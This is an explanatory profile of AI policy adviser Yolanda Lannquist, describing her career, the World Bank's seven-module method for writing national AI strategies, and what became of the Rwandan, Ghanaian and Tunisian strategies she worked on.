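# Yolanda Lannquist on national AI strategies and global AI governance

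## Who is Yolanda Lannquist, and what has she worked on?

Yolanda Lannquist is an adviser on artificial intelligence (AI) policy whose main work has been helping African governments write national AI strategies. A national AI strategy sets a country's goals for AI and the policies, budget and bodies meant to reach them. From 2019 to 2024 Lannquist was Director of Global AI Governance at The Future Society, a nonprofit that researches AI governance and advises governments on it. She now works independently, advising The Future Society and Germany's development agency, GIZ, and has consulted for the World Bank. She also belongs to two expert groups at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that has issued principles for AI.

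Little of this work appeared under Lannquist's name. Ministries issued the strategies, and the organisations she worked for issued most of the rest. Readers who want to know what she thinks first have to work out which texts express her own views.

### Career

The fullest account of her career is *Yolanda Lannquist*, an undated profile on the OECD's AI policy website. She seems to have supplied it herself, and other sources confirm only parts of it. She has bachelor's degrees in economics and in European studies from Columbia University, and a master's degree in public policy from the Harvard Kennedy School. Before joining The Future Society, she held at least three jobs. She researched human capital at The Conference Board, a business research group in New York, and worked on digital trade and regulation at the US embassy in Paris. As a consultant in Copenhagen, she advised Fortune 500 companies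 on machine learning, innovation and market strategy. The profile doesn't give years for these jobs, so it is unclear which came before Harvard.

It is hard to tell when she started working for The Future Society. The profile says her directorship began in 2019, but a photograph on The Future Society's web page about the 2018 Digital Society Conference has a title that names her as moderator of a panel in Berlin on the private sector's role in AI governance. She probably did some work for the organisation in 2018 and took a staff post, or the director's title, a year later. "Director of Global AI Governance" may also have been the last of several titles, since people who have left an organisation often list their final title for the whole period.

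By 2020 she was working on Rwanda's strategy. That year's programme for the Internet Governance Forum, an annual United Nations meeting on internet policy, lists her as presenting the Rwandan project with Philip Gasaatura, a colleague from The Future Society, and Kim Schulte of GIZ. According to the OECD profile, she led the development of four national AI strategies in Africa between 2020 and 2025, together with GIZ and government ministries. The claim that she led this work rests on the profile, since the forum's programme shows that she had a visible part in the Rwandan project but not how the team divided the work.

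Lannquist left the directorship in 2024, but the profile dates her work on the African strategies through 2025, which fits her present role as an adviser to GIZ. For the World Bank, she worked on AI policy in developing countries, and a handbook the Bank published in 2025 lists her as a consultant. The profile also describes her as an appointed expert on AI at *The Economist* but gives no details of the appointment.

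Lannquist is a member of the OECD's network of AI experts, ONE AI, where she belongs to the groups on AI risk and accountability and on AI incidents. The OECD classifies her as a representative of civil society rather than of a government or company.

There is no sign of a new role for Lannquist in 2026, and her OECD profile still described her as an independent adviser that March. The Future Society has meanwhile given its international work to Niki Iliadis. Its staff page, *Niki Iliadis*, lists Iliadis as leading the portfolio on international AI governance, including relations with the OECD and the United Nations.

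### What a national AI strategy is, and why governments write them

National AI strategies are recent. The World Bank's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Development in the Post-COVID-19 Era* (2021) cites early examples including a 2017 plan from Finland's economics ministry and, from 2018, a French report led by Cédric Villani and a discussion paper from NITI Aayog, the Indian government's think tank. By 2025 governments had published more than 75, according to *Devising a Strategic Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (Bjurman Bergman and Appaya, 2025), the World Bank handbook on which Lannquist worked. Adoption is rising in the Global South (low- and middle-income countries), but gaps remain, above all in Africa.

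National AI strategies range from public announcements to comprehensive plans. Bjurman Bergman and Appaya use "strategy" for the high-level vision and priorities, and "policy" for the rules and initiatives that put the vision into practice, but they acknowledge that people use the two words interchangeably. Rwanda calls its document a policy, for example, but it still counts as a national AI strategy.

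A national AI strategy sets out a government's view of how, when and in which sectors the country will adopt AI. It also has to address what adoption depends on, such as infrastructure, skills, regulation and ethical safeguards. World Bank staff compared the mission and vision statements of 30 strategies and found that most governments want economic gains from AI and want them shared across regions and social groups. Responsible use is another recurring theme. Some governments also want a particular role in the world market, for example as a supplier of AI products or as a "global test bed".

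Governments had several reasons to begin. One was the prospect of economic growth. The World Bank's analysts cited a 2017 forecast by the consultancy PwC that AI would raise global output by 14 percent, or $15.7 trillion, in 2030. Such forecasts come from firms that sell advice on AI, but they gave finance ministers an estimate of the possible gains. Another reason was fear of harm at home, including surveillance, job losses, the dominance of a few large companies, and systems that work badly for people who are poorly represented in the training data. This last risk is greater in developing countries because most AI systems come from elsewhere.

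For poorer countries, the strongest reason for a national AI strategy was the fear of falling behind. The United States and China dominated investment in AI start-ups in the 2010s, and more than half of the developing world's population lacked basic digital skills. The World Bank's analysts observed that countries with early and broad adoption of AI, such as South Korea, Canada and China, also had governments that set a national strategic direction. This is weak evidence that strategies work, because the analysts also found that AI development was concentrated in countries with local talent, a research base and capital, and those advantages alone could explain the early adoption.

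The gap has not closed. Bjurman Bergman and Appaya, drawing on 2024 research, report that low-income countries account for 1 percent of the traffic to popular generative AI tools. They warn of a widening "AI divide" between countries in the ability to build, use and govern AI. They say a country that adopts AI late may find it harder to create well-paid jobs in high-skill services, and so lose one of the routes out of poverty.

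Not every country needs a separate AI strategy. According to the handbook, a government can instead fold AI into a wider digital plan, or rely on sector rules, non-binding guidance and international principles. It describes a national strategy as most effective where some central leadership already exists and national and local bodies broadly agree, and says any strategy needs enough money, staff and technology. Governments must also choose how much to steer AI development. The World Bank's 2021 review distinguished governments that direct it, those that mainly create good conditions for companies, and those that leave it to the market. The review found the hands-off approach uncommon among the countries leading in adoption.

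### Why ministries hire advisers, and who employs them

Bjurman Bergman and Appaya say that many governments seek outside help with their AI strategies to supplement their own expertise, because the field is new and the work takes a lot of resources. The help comes from United Nations agencies, the World Bank, specialised nonprofits and the development agencies of single countries. The explanation is plausible, though the World Bank is itself one of the suppliers. Lannquist has worked for the World Bank, the nonprofit The Future Society and the German development agency GIZ.

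The Future Society dates from 2014. Nicolas Miailhe co-founded it and first ran it as a project inside the Harvard Kennedy School, according to his OECD speaker page. Lannquist took her master's degree at the school, but it is not clear whether she first encountered the organisation there. The Future Society later became an independent charity under US tax law, and its listing on Idealist, a nonprofit jobs site, describes its activities as policy research, advice, meetings and education.

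The organisation was small in the years when the African work began. Its tax returns showed revenue of $996,245 in 2020 and $755,388 in 2021, according to InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups. Its donors included the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which gave $250,000 in 2022. An organisation of this size cannot put a large team on each country, so a director may well have personally done a substantial share of the work on a project.

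In 2020, The Future Society told the Internet Governance Forum that it was starting a programme to advise governments on AI strategies, with a focus on the Global South. It had already been analysing countries' AI strategies with the World Bank's Digital Development Partnership. It argued that developing countries had "more to gain, more to lose" from AI than others. Its emphasis has since shifted to safety rules for powerful AI systems and common ways of reporting AI incidents, and it now mainly wants to help "middle powers", according to *International AI Governance*, the current description of its international work.

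FAIR Forward is the GIZ programme that supports AI policy and AI development in African and Asian countries. In Rwanda, it handled implementation, while the Ministry of ICT and Innovation (MINICT) and the Rwanda Utilities Regulatory Authority represented the government. Lannquist worked for The Future Society, a nonprofit that supported the drafting through GIZ, a foreign development agency. The document belonged to the Rwandan state, and any of these parties could have changed the text before it was published.

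### Signed, credited and institutional texts

Public searches turn up two texts that Lannquist signed and no interviews with her. Programmes and photograph titles, such as those for the Berlin panel and the Rwanda session, list the subjects of her talks but not what she said.

Both texts signed by Lannquist are about AI and cybersecurity. She wrote *How do we govern the complex intersection between AI and cybersecurity?*, an article on the OECD's AI website, with Jia Yuan Loke, Cyrus Hodes and Roman Yampolskiy. It opens with a scenario in which an attacker seizes control of the operating system of a self-driving vehicle taking commuters to work. The other text is a 2020 report from The Future Society, *The Intersection and Governance of Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity*, which the World Bank cited in its 2021 review under "Lannquist, Yolanda and others". (The entry just above it,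 a 2017 article on blockchains, is by a different author, Ashley Lannquist.) These two texts are the safest guide to her views, though she wrote both with others. Neither title concerns national strategies or developing countries, the subjects she has spent most of her time on.

Johan Bjurman Bergman, the lead author, and Sharmista Appaya prepared the World Bank handbook "with substantial inputs from" Lannquist and two other consultants, Jane Munga and Aishwarya Viswanathan. The acknowledgement is good evidence that she shaped the handbook, but it doesn't identify which parts. A recommendation in it may be hers, or may come from a colleague, a peer reviewer or the Bank's own earlier research. It is therefore fairest to treat the handbook as a statement of an approach she helped to develop.

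MINICT's *Artificial Intelligence Background*, a page on the ministry's website, credits only organisations with developing Rwanda's policy: MINICT and the utilities regulator, with support from GIZ FAIR Forward, the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution Rwanda and The Future Society. The policy itself, MINICT's *The National AI Policy* (2023), names no individual authors but includes The Future Society in its list of abbreviations. Only outside sources, chiefly the 2020 forum programme, connect Lannquist by name with the project.

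The government's language is nevertheless close to its advisers'. The Future Society wrote in the description of its 2020 session that AI could "dramatically improve lives and livelihoods across Rwanda" and that the opportunities were "inextricably connected" with risks. MINICT uses both phrases, almost unchanged and in the same order, on its page about the finished policy. The overlap shows that the partners shared text, but not who wrote it first. The ministry may have taken the wording from its advisers, or both may have taken it from an earlier project document by Rwandan officials or GIZ staff. A sentence in the policy is therefore evidence of what the Rwandan government was willing to adopt, but attributing the same view to Lannquist would require a text she signed or a recorded statement.

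## How does she advise a government to write a national AI strategy?

The World Bank's 2025 handbook, to which Lannquist gave "substantial inputs" under lead author Johan Bjurman Bergman, is the closest thing to a written account of her method. At least one part came from others, as Bjurman Bergman and Appaya credit a separate Bank team with the analysis of what a country needs before it can use AI. The Bank published a briefing note for decision makers, *Devising a Strategic Approach to AI*, in March 2025 and the full handbook in June.

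The handbook estimates that governments usually take 8 to 10 months to write a strategy. It divides the work into seven modules across three phases: about two months for preparation (modules 1 and 2), four or five for design (modules 3 to 5), and two or three for the launch (modules 6 and 7). It gives no times for individual modules, which can overlap or repeat within a phase. Drafting probably takes little of this time. In Nigeria, more than 120 people produced a draft strategy in a four-day workshop.

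### The four foundations

Bjurman Bergman and Appaya say a country needs four foundations to develop or use AI. Connectivity means reliable electricity, broadband and devices that can run AI. Compute is the processing power to train and run AI models, whether in a data centre, through the cloud or on a phone. Context is digitised, well-managed data that reflects local conditions and languages, along with models that local developers can adapt. Competency covers skills, from the basic literacy to use AI safely to the training needed to build it.

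Two "enablers" rest on these foundations: rules for responsible AI, and an innovation ecosystem of investors, researchers and start-ups. In one example of work on the foundations, Nigeria's government proposed a public-private computing facility for researchers, start-ups and public bodies, and a language model for Nigerian languages.

The handbook describes spending on power, broadband and digital skills as "no-regrets" investment, because these foundations are useful whatever happens with AI. It also describes "small AI" as promising. These compact models are built for one purpose, need less data and can run on phones, so a country with weak foundations could start with them.

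### Preparation: modules 1 and 2

In module 1, the government chooses a body to lead the work, usually the technology ministry or one that has already worked on AI. That body sets up a task force with skills in areas such as data science, law, economics, education and project management. An explicit mandate from the head of state or government helps, since the task force will need other ministries to cooperate. The module also produces written terms of reference for the task force. The handbook's sample terms provide for a steering committee that meets monthly, a working group for each part of the strategy, and cabinet approval of the second draft.

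Bjurman Bergman and Appaya describe three ways to organise the task force:

- In the "internal teams" model, a dedicated group works only on the strategy, inside the lead ministry.
- In the "hub-and-spoke" model, a small central team coordinates specialists from other ministries and sectors, who contribute part-time. This costs less and brings in more of the government.
- In the "international partnership" model, outside experts or organisations join the team.

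The last of these is Lannquist's own line of work, and the handbook lists its drawbacks. A country that relies on outside experts may gain little expertise of its own. The experts may also lack the access, local knowledge and authority to consult people properly or to assign tasks to ministries. The handbook recommends that a government team stay in charge, keep all the documents and have the outsiders train local counterparts.

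In module 2, the task force works out where the country stands on AI. It collects existing policies that affect AI, such as data-protection law and the digital strategy, and lists the people to consult, including at least ten local AI practitioners if possible. It then assesses the foundations and enablers, using official statistics, desk research and consultations. One suggested measure is the share of civil servants with reliable high-speed internet at work. The task force can use international AI rankings to start the discussion, but these rely on secondary sources and can be less accurate for poorer countries. By the end of the module, the task force has a policy overview, a stakeholder map and an assessment of the country's readiness.

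### Design: modules 3 to 5

In Module 3, the task force sets the strategy's objectives, mission and vision, preferably in a workshop with people from the stakeholder map. One of the handbook's examples is Rwanda's ambition to become a global centre for AI research. The task force also considers where the country could fit in the international AI industry. Uganda, for instance, has firms that label training data, and Malaysia makes and assembles semiconductors.

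In Module 4, the task force chooses priority sectors of the economy by scoring them against agreed criteria, such as likely benefit and readiness. It also compiles a vetted list of examples of AI already in use. After analysing the country's strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats, it groups the planned work under five to eight "pillars", such as skills or infrastructure, and stakeholders endorse them.

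Healthcare was a priority in 25 of the 30 national strategies that World Bank staff compared. But the advice on data in Bjurman Bergman and Appaya supports starting with projects in other sectors. Agriculture and the environment tend to involve less personal information and fewer regulations, while banks and online retailers already hold large digital datasets. A government could reasonably keep healthcare as a long-term priority and run its first pilots in one of these easier sectors.

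In module 5, the task force compares each objective with existing policy in a gap analysis, then writes a set of actions for each pillar to close the gaps. The ministries that will carry out the actions should take part. The actions should be "SMART" (specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and timebound). One example is deploying AI systems in ten government agencies by 2027. That target is easy to check, but an agency could meet it with a system that nobody uses.

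### Launch: modules 6 and 7

In Module 6, the task force turns the actions into an implementation plan that gives each one a responsible organisation, an expected output, an indicator and a deadline. The task force also decides who will oversee the strategy after it disbands, often the digital ministry or a specialised AI office. Malaysia placed a coordination unit under the prime minister's office, then launched a National AI Office in December 2024.

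The module also produces a communications plan and a results framework for tracking progress. The material for the communications plan includes a table of "misconceptions", one of which is that AI will quickly surpass human intelligence and become impossible to control. The suggested answer is that current technology is "still far from reaching that level". AI progress since then has made that answer hard to defend, and a ministry should rewrite the entry before using it.

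In module 7, the government formally adopts the strategy, by legislation or ministerial declaration depending on the country, and sets up a body to oversee it. That body publishes progress reports and evaluates the strategy annually or at its midpoint. Bjurman Bergman and Appaya suggest writing regular reviews into the strategy, with a revision every three to five years.

The handbook's biggest omission is budgeting. It says that a strategy needs sufficient funding, and it lists "resources" among the contents of the implementation plan. But none of the 20 activities in its seven modules is to estimate the strategy's cost or find the funds, so a finance ministry could receive a finished strategy without knowing how much it would cost.

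### From a national goal to an indicator

Two sample tables in Bjurman Bergman and Appaya use the same goal, so readers can follow it from the policy gap analysis in module 5 to the results framework in module 6.

| Stage | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Accelerate responsible AI innovation and adoption in the private sector |
| Existing policies | National digital economy policy; digital finance strategy |
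| Current position | 91st in the World Bank's B-READY index; poor access to credit; very little venture capital |
| Actions to close the gap | Innovation hubs; incentives for adoption in particular sectors; partnerships between universities and industry |
| Action to track | Tax incentives, grants and low-interest loans for smaller firms that want to adopt AI |
| Intermediate indicator | Number of smaller firms piloting AI, with a 2024 baseline and annual targets to 2028 |
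| Outcome indicator | Share of all registered firms that offer AI-based services to customers |

Smaller firms lack credit, so the government subsidises their adoption of AI, counts the pilots each year and checks whether AI spreads through the economy. The figures are blank for each government to fill in.

The measurements are weaker than the logic. B-READY ranks business conditions, so it gives no baseline for the use of AI. The outcome indicator counts firms that sell AI-based services, so it misses a factory that uses AI to find faults, although adoption is half of the goal. The data would come from an annual survey of stakeholders, and firms already interested in AI are the most likely to reply. Even an accurately measured rise wouldn't show that the subsidies worked, because AI is spreading anyway. The government would learn much more by adding a question on AI use to the national business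 survey and comparing subsidized firms with similar unsubsidized ones.

### Interviews and workshops

The task force consults people throughout the process. Bjurman Bergman and Appaya suggest 10 to 30 interviews to find existing uses of AI, 10 to 20 on strengths and weaknesses, and about 10 interviews or focus groups on proposed actions. The total is about 30 to 60 if the task force holds them separately, but it can combine the first two rounds. The process also includes three workshops: one on the mission and vision, one to check the pillars and one to check the implementation plan.

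In the interview guide, interviewers explain the project and then ask a broad question, such as "Is our country ready for AI?", to find out how much the person knows. They then press for specifics about who, what, where, when, why and how. They finish by explaining the next steps and giving a contact for later comments.

For workshops, the guide recommends an experienced outside facilitator, perhaps from a trusted civil society organisation, who can restrain dominant speakers and draw out quiet ones. Participants write ideas on sticky notes before the group discusses them and agrees on priorities. The sample agenda lasts six hours, with a little over three for discussion. The organisers send round a summary within a week. The detail suggests that someone who had run such sessions wrote the guides. It could well have been Lannquist or one of the other contributors.

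Consultation can still miss most of the public. The Global Center on AI Governance, which studies AI policy in Africa, reports that only small elite groups tend to know about the effects of new technologies and take part in consultations. The handbook's main answer is the citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen people hear from experts and make recommendations. Belgium convened a 60-member assembly on AI in 2024. But the seven modules don't require one, and a task force short of time would probably leave it out.

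### Where the method came from

An earlier version of this thinking appears in the World Bank's May 2021 review of AI policy in eleven countries, which drew on a background report that the Bank prepared with The Future Society. The acknowledgements list Lannquist second in The Future Society's team of five, after its president, Nicolas Miailhe. Her title there is "Head of Research and Advisory", which suggests that she became Director of Global AI Governance later than 2019, the date in her OECD profile.

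The reviewers gathered documents and interviewed experts between February 2019 and July 2020. They sorted what they found into eight policy domains:

- scientific research
- AI talent
- support for entrepreneurs
- ethical standards
- access to data
- AI in the public sector
- AI in selected industries
- the government's own capacity to govern AI

They also distinguished six kinds of instrument that a government can use in any domain: legal reform, public programmes, soft law such as technical standards and codes of conduct, partnerships with other stakeholders, new research centres, and direct funding. The domains came from earlier work by other researchers and the European Commission. The Future Society and the Bank developed the instruments together, so the instruments reflect the work of Lannquist's team more directly than the domains do.

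The World Bank review labels its three roles for government "directing", "enabling" and "laissez-faire", from most to least active. For Finland and the United Arab Emirates, the reviewers made grids of domains and instruments and marked each cell as directing, enabling or no initiative. Finland mostly enabled, for example by inviting companies to write and share their own ethical guidelines. The Emirates directed more, appointing a minister for AI in 2017 and choosing sectors for pilots. The grids give no evidence on which style works better, and the reviewers accepted that others might mark the cells differently.

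The 2021 review describes what governments had done, while the 2025 handbook, which draws on more than 30 strategies, advises them on how to proceed. None of the review's eight domains covered electricity, broadband or computing power, which make up two of the handbook's four foundations. Research was the first domain in 2021, but in the handbook it is only a part of competency, and much more of the advice is about using AI. The handbook drops the three roles, although Bjurman Bergman and Appaya want governments to be an "active facilitator" of innovation, which is close to the enabling role. They also advise governments to reconsider strategies written before the generative AI breakthroughs of late 2022.

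These changes suit poorer countries, where unreliable power is a more pressing problem than a shortage of AI laboratories. It isn't clear how far Lannquist was responsible for them. The handbook's reference list omits the 2021 review, so the evidence linking the two is their similar content and the people who worked on both.

### Do countries write strategies too early?

The Global Center on AI Governance raises the most serious objection to this kind of work in an article on Kenya and Zambia. It argues that many African governments are building AI strategies on digital plans they never carried out. Zambia's strategy runs only from 2024 to 2026, but reliable power and rural connectivity will take much longer. The Center also doubts that governments which struggled to enforce data-protection law can enforce AI rules in hospitals and schools. It fears that the focus on AI crowds out other useful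 technologies, and that foreign advisers' priorities may shape these strategies. It would prefer targeted rules for problems such as liability, and a broader technology strategy tied to national development plans.

The article also gives reasons to have a separate strategy. It can show commitment, set priorities for spending and give investors more certainty.

Bjurman Bergman and Appaya accept part of the objection in advance, writing that their handbook "does not presume that every country needs a national AI strategy". They advise governments to reconsider periodically whether and when they need a separate strategy, and to learn from the failures of earlier digital plans. Governments should also have committed leaders, suitable technology and funding before they design any use of AI. But Bjurman Bergman and Appaya also argue against waiting, because countries that adopt AI late miss out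 on well-paid jobs and because work on the foundations has "no-regrets" value.

This is a reasonable reply, but the process doesn't put it into practice. It doesn't include a step where the government decides whether to continue, and it sets no minimum level of power, data or skills. The sample terms of reference require the task force to develop a strategy, so its members are unlikely to conclude that the country should wait. Careful preparation also doesn't guarantee a good strategy. Kenya and Zambia both assessed their starting position and consulted widely, much as the handbook recommends, but the Global Center on AI Governance still found their strategies lacking.

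The disagreement is about whether writing a strategy speeds up work on power, data and skills or distracts from it, and there is little evidence either way. The World Bank reviewers said in 2021 that it was too early to identify best practices, and in 2025 the handbook still described evidence-based practices as lacking. The Blavatnik School of Government's *The Global Landscape of National AI Strategies* (2026) announces a new working paper on the subject by Roxana Radu for the Bank.

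Because the modules can stand alone, a cautious government could change the order of the work. It could first assess its foundations and estimate the cost of closing the gaps, and only then decide whether to appoint a task force to write a strategy.

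## What became of the African strategies she worked on?

The World Bank handbook allows 8 to 10 months for writing a national AI strategy. The countries where Lannquist worked took much longer to get from first meetings to an official document. Rwanda began in 2020 and approved its policy in April 2023. Ghana held workshops in 2022 and launched its strategy in April 2026. Tunisia produced a roadmap, but it is doubtful that the government ever adopted a full strategy.

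### Which four countries?

Lannquist led four African strategies, according to her OECD profile, which doesn't name the countries. In 2022 she named three of them, Rwanda, Ghana and Tunisia, and said "we led the development" of their strategies, according to the transcript of the Internet Governance Forum panel *Afro-feminist AI Governance* (2022). "We" meant The Future Society, working with GIZ, the ministries and Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments. The Future Society seems to have bid for the work, because the live captions read "one by competitive tender", probably a mishearing of "won".

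The governments describe The Future Society's part more modestly. Rwanda's ministry credits it with "support". Ghana's Ministry of Communications and Digitalisation wrote in *Ghana National AI Strategy* that it led the work itself, with "facilitation" by The Future Society. Both accounts could be accurate if the advisers ran the workshops and drafted the text while the ministry decided what went into it.

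The evidence for Lannquist's personal role is strongest for Rwanda, where she presented the project in 2020, and Ghana, where The Future Society named her among the organisers of a workshop. For Tunisia, the only evidence is her own statement on the panel.

No public source names the fourth country. Her profile dates the work from 2020 to 2025, so the project probably came after the 2022 panel. Kenya looks like a candidate because GIZ supported the strategy it published in March 2025. But Lannquist isn't among the technical experts, working group members or steering committee members listed in an annex to the Government of Kenya's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025). *The AI Policy Playbook* (Anthony, Govender and colleagues, 2024) lists South Africa and Uganda as FAIR Forward's other African partners. The fourth country could be one of these, or it could be outside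 the programme like Tunisia, which isn't on the list of partners.

### Rwanda: a detailed plan with little money

The Rwandan government engaged The Future Society for 2020 and 2021, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *AI Commons for Humanity* (2020). The work began with an assessment of what helped and hindered AI in Rwanda. MINICT reports that more than 120 people took part in consultations that included eight workshops, eight surveys and interviews.

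The policy has six priority areas, which MINICT sorts into enablers, accelerators and a safeguard:

| Priority area | Role | Example of a planned action |
|---|---|---|
| Skills and AI literacy | Enabler | AI modules in the school curriculum, with training for teachers |
| Infrastructure and computing power | Enabler | A feasibility study for a continental AI hub |
| Data | Enabler | A task force to write standards for sharing data |
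| AI in the public sector | Accelerator | A fund to share the risk of research and development |
| AI in the private sector | Accelerator | Government co-investment in AI companies |
| Ethical guidelines | Safeguard | AI ethics officers across government institutions |

MINICT made 14 recommendations in these areas and chose five sectors where it expected high rewards: healthcare, banking and digital payments, e-commerce and trade, transport, and agriculture.

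The implementation plan covers five financial years from 2023/24. It gives each activity a lead institution and, in the full version, a budget, which the handbook's modules don't require. The first two priority areas alone contain at least 39 activities, from a skills assessment to a special visa for AI talent. The plan assigned three of the first six activities to a Responsible AI Office that did not yet exist. MINICT proposed to set it up inside the ministry within a year, with a mandate to coordinate the other institutions.

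Many of the indicators measure activity, such as the number of professionals trained or people reached by an awareness campaign. A more useful one is the change in the cost of cloud computing in Rwandan francs, because a start-up would notice it.

The plan's reported cost was $76.5 million over five years, of which about $1.2 million, less than 2 percent, was funded at the time. The budget was therefore more a request for funding from donors and the finance ministry than a spending plan.

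Rwanda's cabinet approved the policy on 20 April 2023, according to *Rwandan government approves National AI Policy* (2023) by the consultancy Access Partnership. Some later accounts, including a Government of Rwanda (2026) statement to the International Labour Conference and the OECD's *AI governance in Africa* (2026), give 2022, which may be when the draft was finished. Access Partnership also called Rwanda the first African country with such a policy, but the OECD lists Mauritius (2018) and Egypt (2020) as earlier.

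Anthony and colleagues, most of them GIZ staff, noted that none of the countries they discussed had started implementing its AI policy by June 2024. That was 14 months after the cabinet approved the policy. FAIR Forward had supported the policy, so its staff had no obvious reason to understate progress.

MINICT has since gained an AI office, whose responsibilities now pass to a new agency, according to iAfrica, a news site. The OECD lists national AI ethics guidelines among Rwanda's initiatives. Njoya (2026) reports in *Rwanda Launches Dedicated AI Agency to Drive Investment and Innovation* that the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub, a programme to spread the use of AI, has secured about 25 billion Rwandan francs ($17 million). Even if all of that counted towards the 2023 plan, it would cover less than a quarter of the cost.

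On 8 June 2026 Rwanda's cabinet approved a National Artificial Intelligence Agency. Paula Ingabire, the minister of ICT and innovation, explained the decision in The New Times' *Inside the newly approved National AI Agency*. She said Rwanda had become one of Africa's leaders in AI readiness, "but readiness is not the same as delivery". Several institutions were doing important work, she said, "yet none holding a single mandate" to drive AI across the country.

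This is a frank assessment of the 2023 arrangement, because coordination was the Responsible AI Office's main purpose. An office inside one ministry may have lacked the authority to direct the others. The agency's broader remit includes infrastructure, skills, ethics, research and commercial use. The agency will build on the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution Rwanda, which UNDP's *Assessment of Rwanda's Potential in AI and Innovation* (2026) identifies as the first African member of a World Economic Forum network. It had no management team when the cabinet approved it.

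The government followed it in July with a new Rwanda Institute of Computing, which KT Press links to a broader effort to match graduates' skills to the labour market. The 2023 policy had called for more university training in AI, but that alone doesn't show the policy led to the institute.

### Ghana: an old structure in a new strategy

Most of the Ghanaian project took place in 2022. On 16 March, experts from government, civil society and companies met on Zoom to discuss principles for ethical AI, according to RAIL KNUST (2022), the Responsible AI Lab at Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology. A survey beforehand had shaped the discussion. On 11 August, The Future Society and its partners held a third workshop for senior officials to review the draft recommendations. Lannquist, Derrydean Dadzie, Robert Okine and Nicolas Miailhe were on the organising team, according to The Future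 Society's *Cross-ministerial consultation workshop for Ghana's National AI Strategy* (2022).

The resulting text covered 2023 to 2033. The OECD lists its eight pillars:

- education and skills
- youth employment
- digital infrastructure
- data governance
- coordination of the AI ecosystem
- adoption of AI in particular sectors
- applied research
- use of AI in the public sector

Ghana did not formally launch this version. After John Dramani Mahama returned to the presidency in January 2025, his government consulted again. According to KNUST's *Ghana Advances National AI Strategy with Multi-Stakeholder Consultation*, the communications ministry held one meeting in Accra with the British High Commission, and KNUST's Responsible AI Lab coordinated the process. MyJoyOnline reported that the minister's representative emphasised data, computing power and a digital workforce at a second consultation,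 on the KNUST campus.

The sources disagree about when Ghana adopted its strategy. The OECD's 2026 overview gives 2023, the first year of the older text. But Mahama launched the strategy in Accra on 24 April 2026, according to *Ghana Launches National AI Strategy to Drive Digital Transformation and Economic Growth* (2026), from Ghana's Ministry of Communication, Digital Technology and Innovations. *Ghana to Launch National AI Strategy on April 24* (2026), from the Ghana Chamber of Telecommunications, reports that the cabinet had approved it before the launch.

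Much of Ghana's earlier strategy, including the structure from the 2022 project, survived a change of government. Digital Watch's *Ghana's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (2023–2033)* gives the old vision as turning Ghana into "an AI-powered society" by 2033. In the Government of Ghana's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), which covers 2025 to 2035, the vision is "Ghana 2035: The AI-Powered Society". The eight pillars that Citi Newsroom (2026) lists for the new version are also nearly the same, although "ecosystem development" has replaced coordination and the public sector pillar now refers to "transformation".

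The clearest additions are financial. The government now wants AI to add 500 billion cedis to GDP by 2035 and plans a National AI Fund that would grow from 5 billion to 15 billion cedis, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President of Ghana launched National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2035* (2026). GhanaWeb (2026) reported that at the launch Mahama also promised $250 million for an AI computing centre. The ministry announced AI training for ministers and performance indicators for government departments. The indicators could matter as much as the money because they let the president see which ministries have not acted.

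### Tunisia: a roadmap and a missing strategy

Much less is public about Tunisia's strategy. On the 2022 panel, Lannquist described digital inclusion, such as affordable internet access and smartphones, as "core" to all three strategies, but she didn't distinguish the recommendations for Tunisia from those for Rwanda and Ghana.

The government does have an AI roadmap. The OECD's *Tunisia AI Roadmap* (2025) describes its objectives and proposed action plan. The objectives include demystifying AI, explaining its effects on jobs and identifying the skills people will need. Another OECD entry dates the roadmap to 2021 and links it to customer-service chatbots that the industry ministry developed with GIZ. The chatbots answer common questions and help people find documents at bodies such as the agency that promotes industry and innovation. The Future Society's work may have contributed to the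 roadmap, since GIZ was involved in both, but no public source directly connects the two.

The OECD's overview lists Tunisia as having adopted a national AI strategy in 2022, but We Are Tech Africa's *Tunisia Announces New Digital Transformation and AI Strategy* reports that a Tunisian minister later described an AI strategy as still "set for launch in 2025". The OECD probably counted the roadmap as a strategy. On the available evidence, Tunisia carried out some projects under the roadmap but did not adopt the strategy that Lannquist described in 2022.

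### Who decides, and who pays?

Critics question how much influence ordinary people had over these documents. An article from University College Dublin treats policy-making in Rwanda and Ghana as political rather than neutral, and raises the question of "on whose terms" Africa will use AI. In Rwanda, the government largely set the terms. It put the coordinating office inside a ministry and proposed a Presidential Council of academic and industry leaders, without mentioning civil society. The consultations reached a little over 120 people in a country of about 14 million.

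Kenya consulted more widely than Rwanda. It used interviews, focus groups, an online survey and town halls whose hosts included a national organisation of disabled people. Wider consultation makes it harder for a ministry to overlook the people an AI system might harm. The Rwandan government did plan an annual public forum to update its ethical guidelines, however, and a technical policy will always depend heavily on specialists.

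A related complaint is that African strategies depend on foreign advisers and donors. Meridian International Center's *AI Horizons* (2026) reports that participants at a Washington roundtable in April 2026 said foreign governments and large technology companies often fund these strategies, while the offices meant to run them lack staff. The same complaint could be made about Rwanda's policy, which was drafted with GIZ and The Future Society.

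The missions in Rwanda's and Ghana's strategies also show signs of a shared template. Rwanda's begins "To leverage AI to power economic growth" and goes on to quality of life and global leadership. Ghana's earlier mission, in Digital Watch's summary, was "To leverage AI for inclusive growth", followed by the same two ideas. Because the missions are so similar and the two projects shared an adviser, it is fair to ask how much of each document came from the country itself, though similar countries can have similar goals and mission statements everywhere tend to sound alike. FAIR Forward now wants others to reuse its work, and its *Lessons learned* (2026) is part of a "replication kit" of guides, datasets and studies.

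The funders know about the criticism. Germany's development ministry, which pays for FAIR Forward, hosted a 2025 discussion on how African countries could avoid "digital neocolonialism", according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness in Africa in a Shifting Geopolitical Landscape* (2025). Anthony and colleagues likewise argue that AI policy should follow each country's needs, and their playbook grew out of a network of African and Asian officials. Kenya's strategy is a more practical answer to the criticism. Germany, the European Union, Canada and Britain supported it, but the lead consultant was a professor at the University of Nairobi. In Ghana, too, a local university took over the coordination in 2025. Foreign money still paid for much of this work, but more of the expertise stayed in the country.

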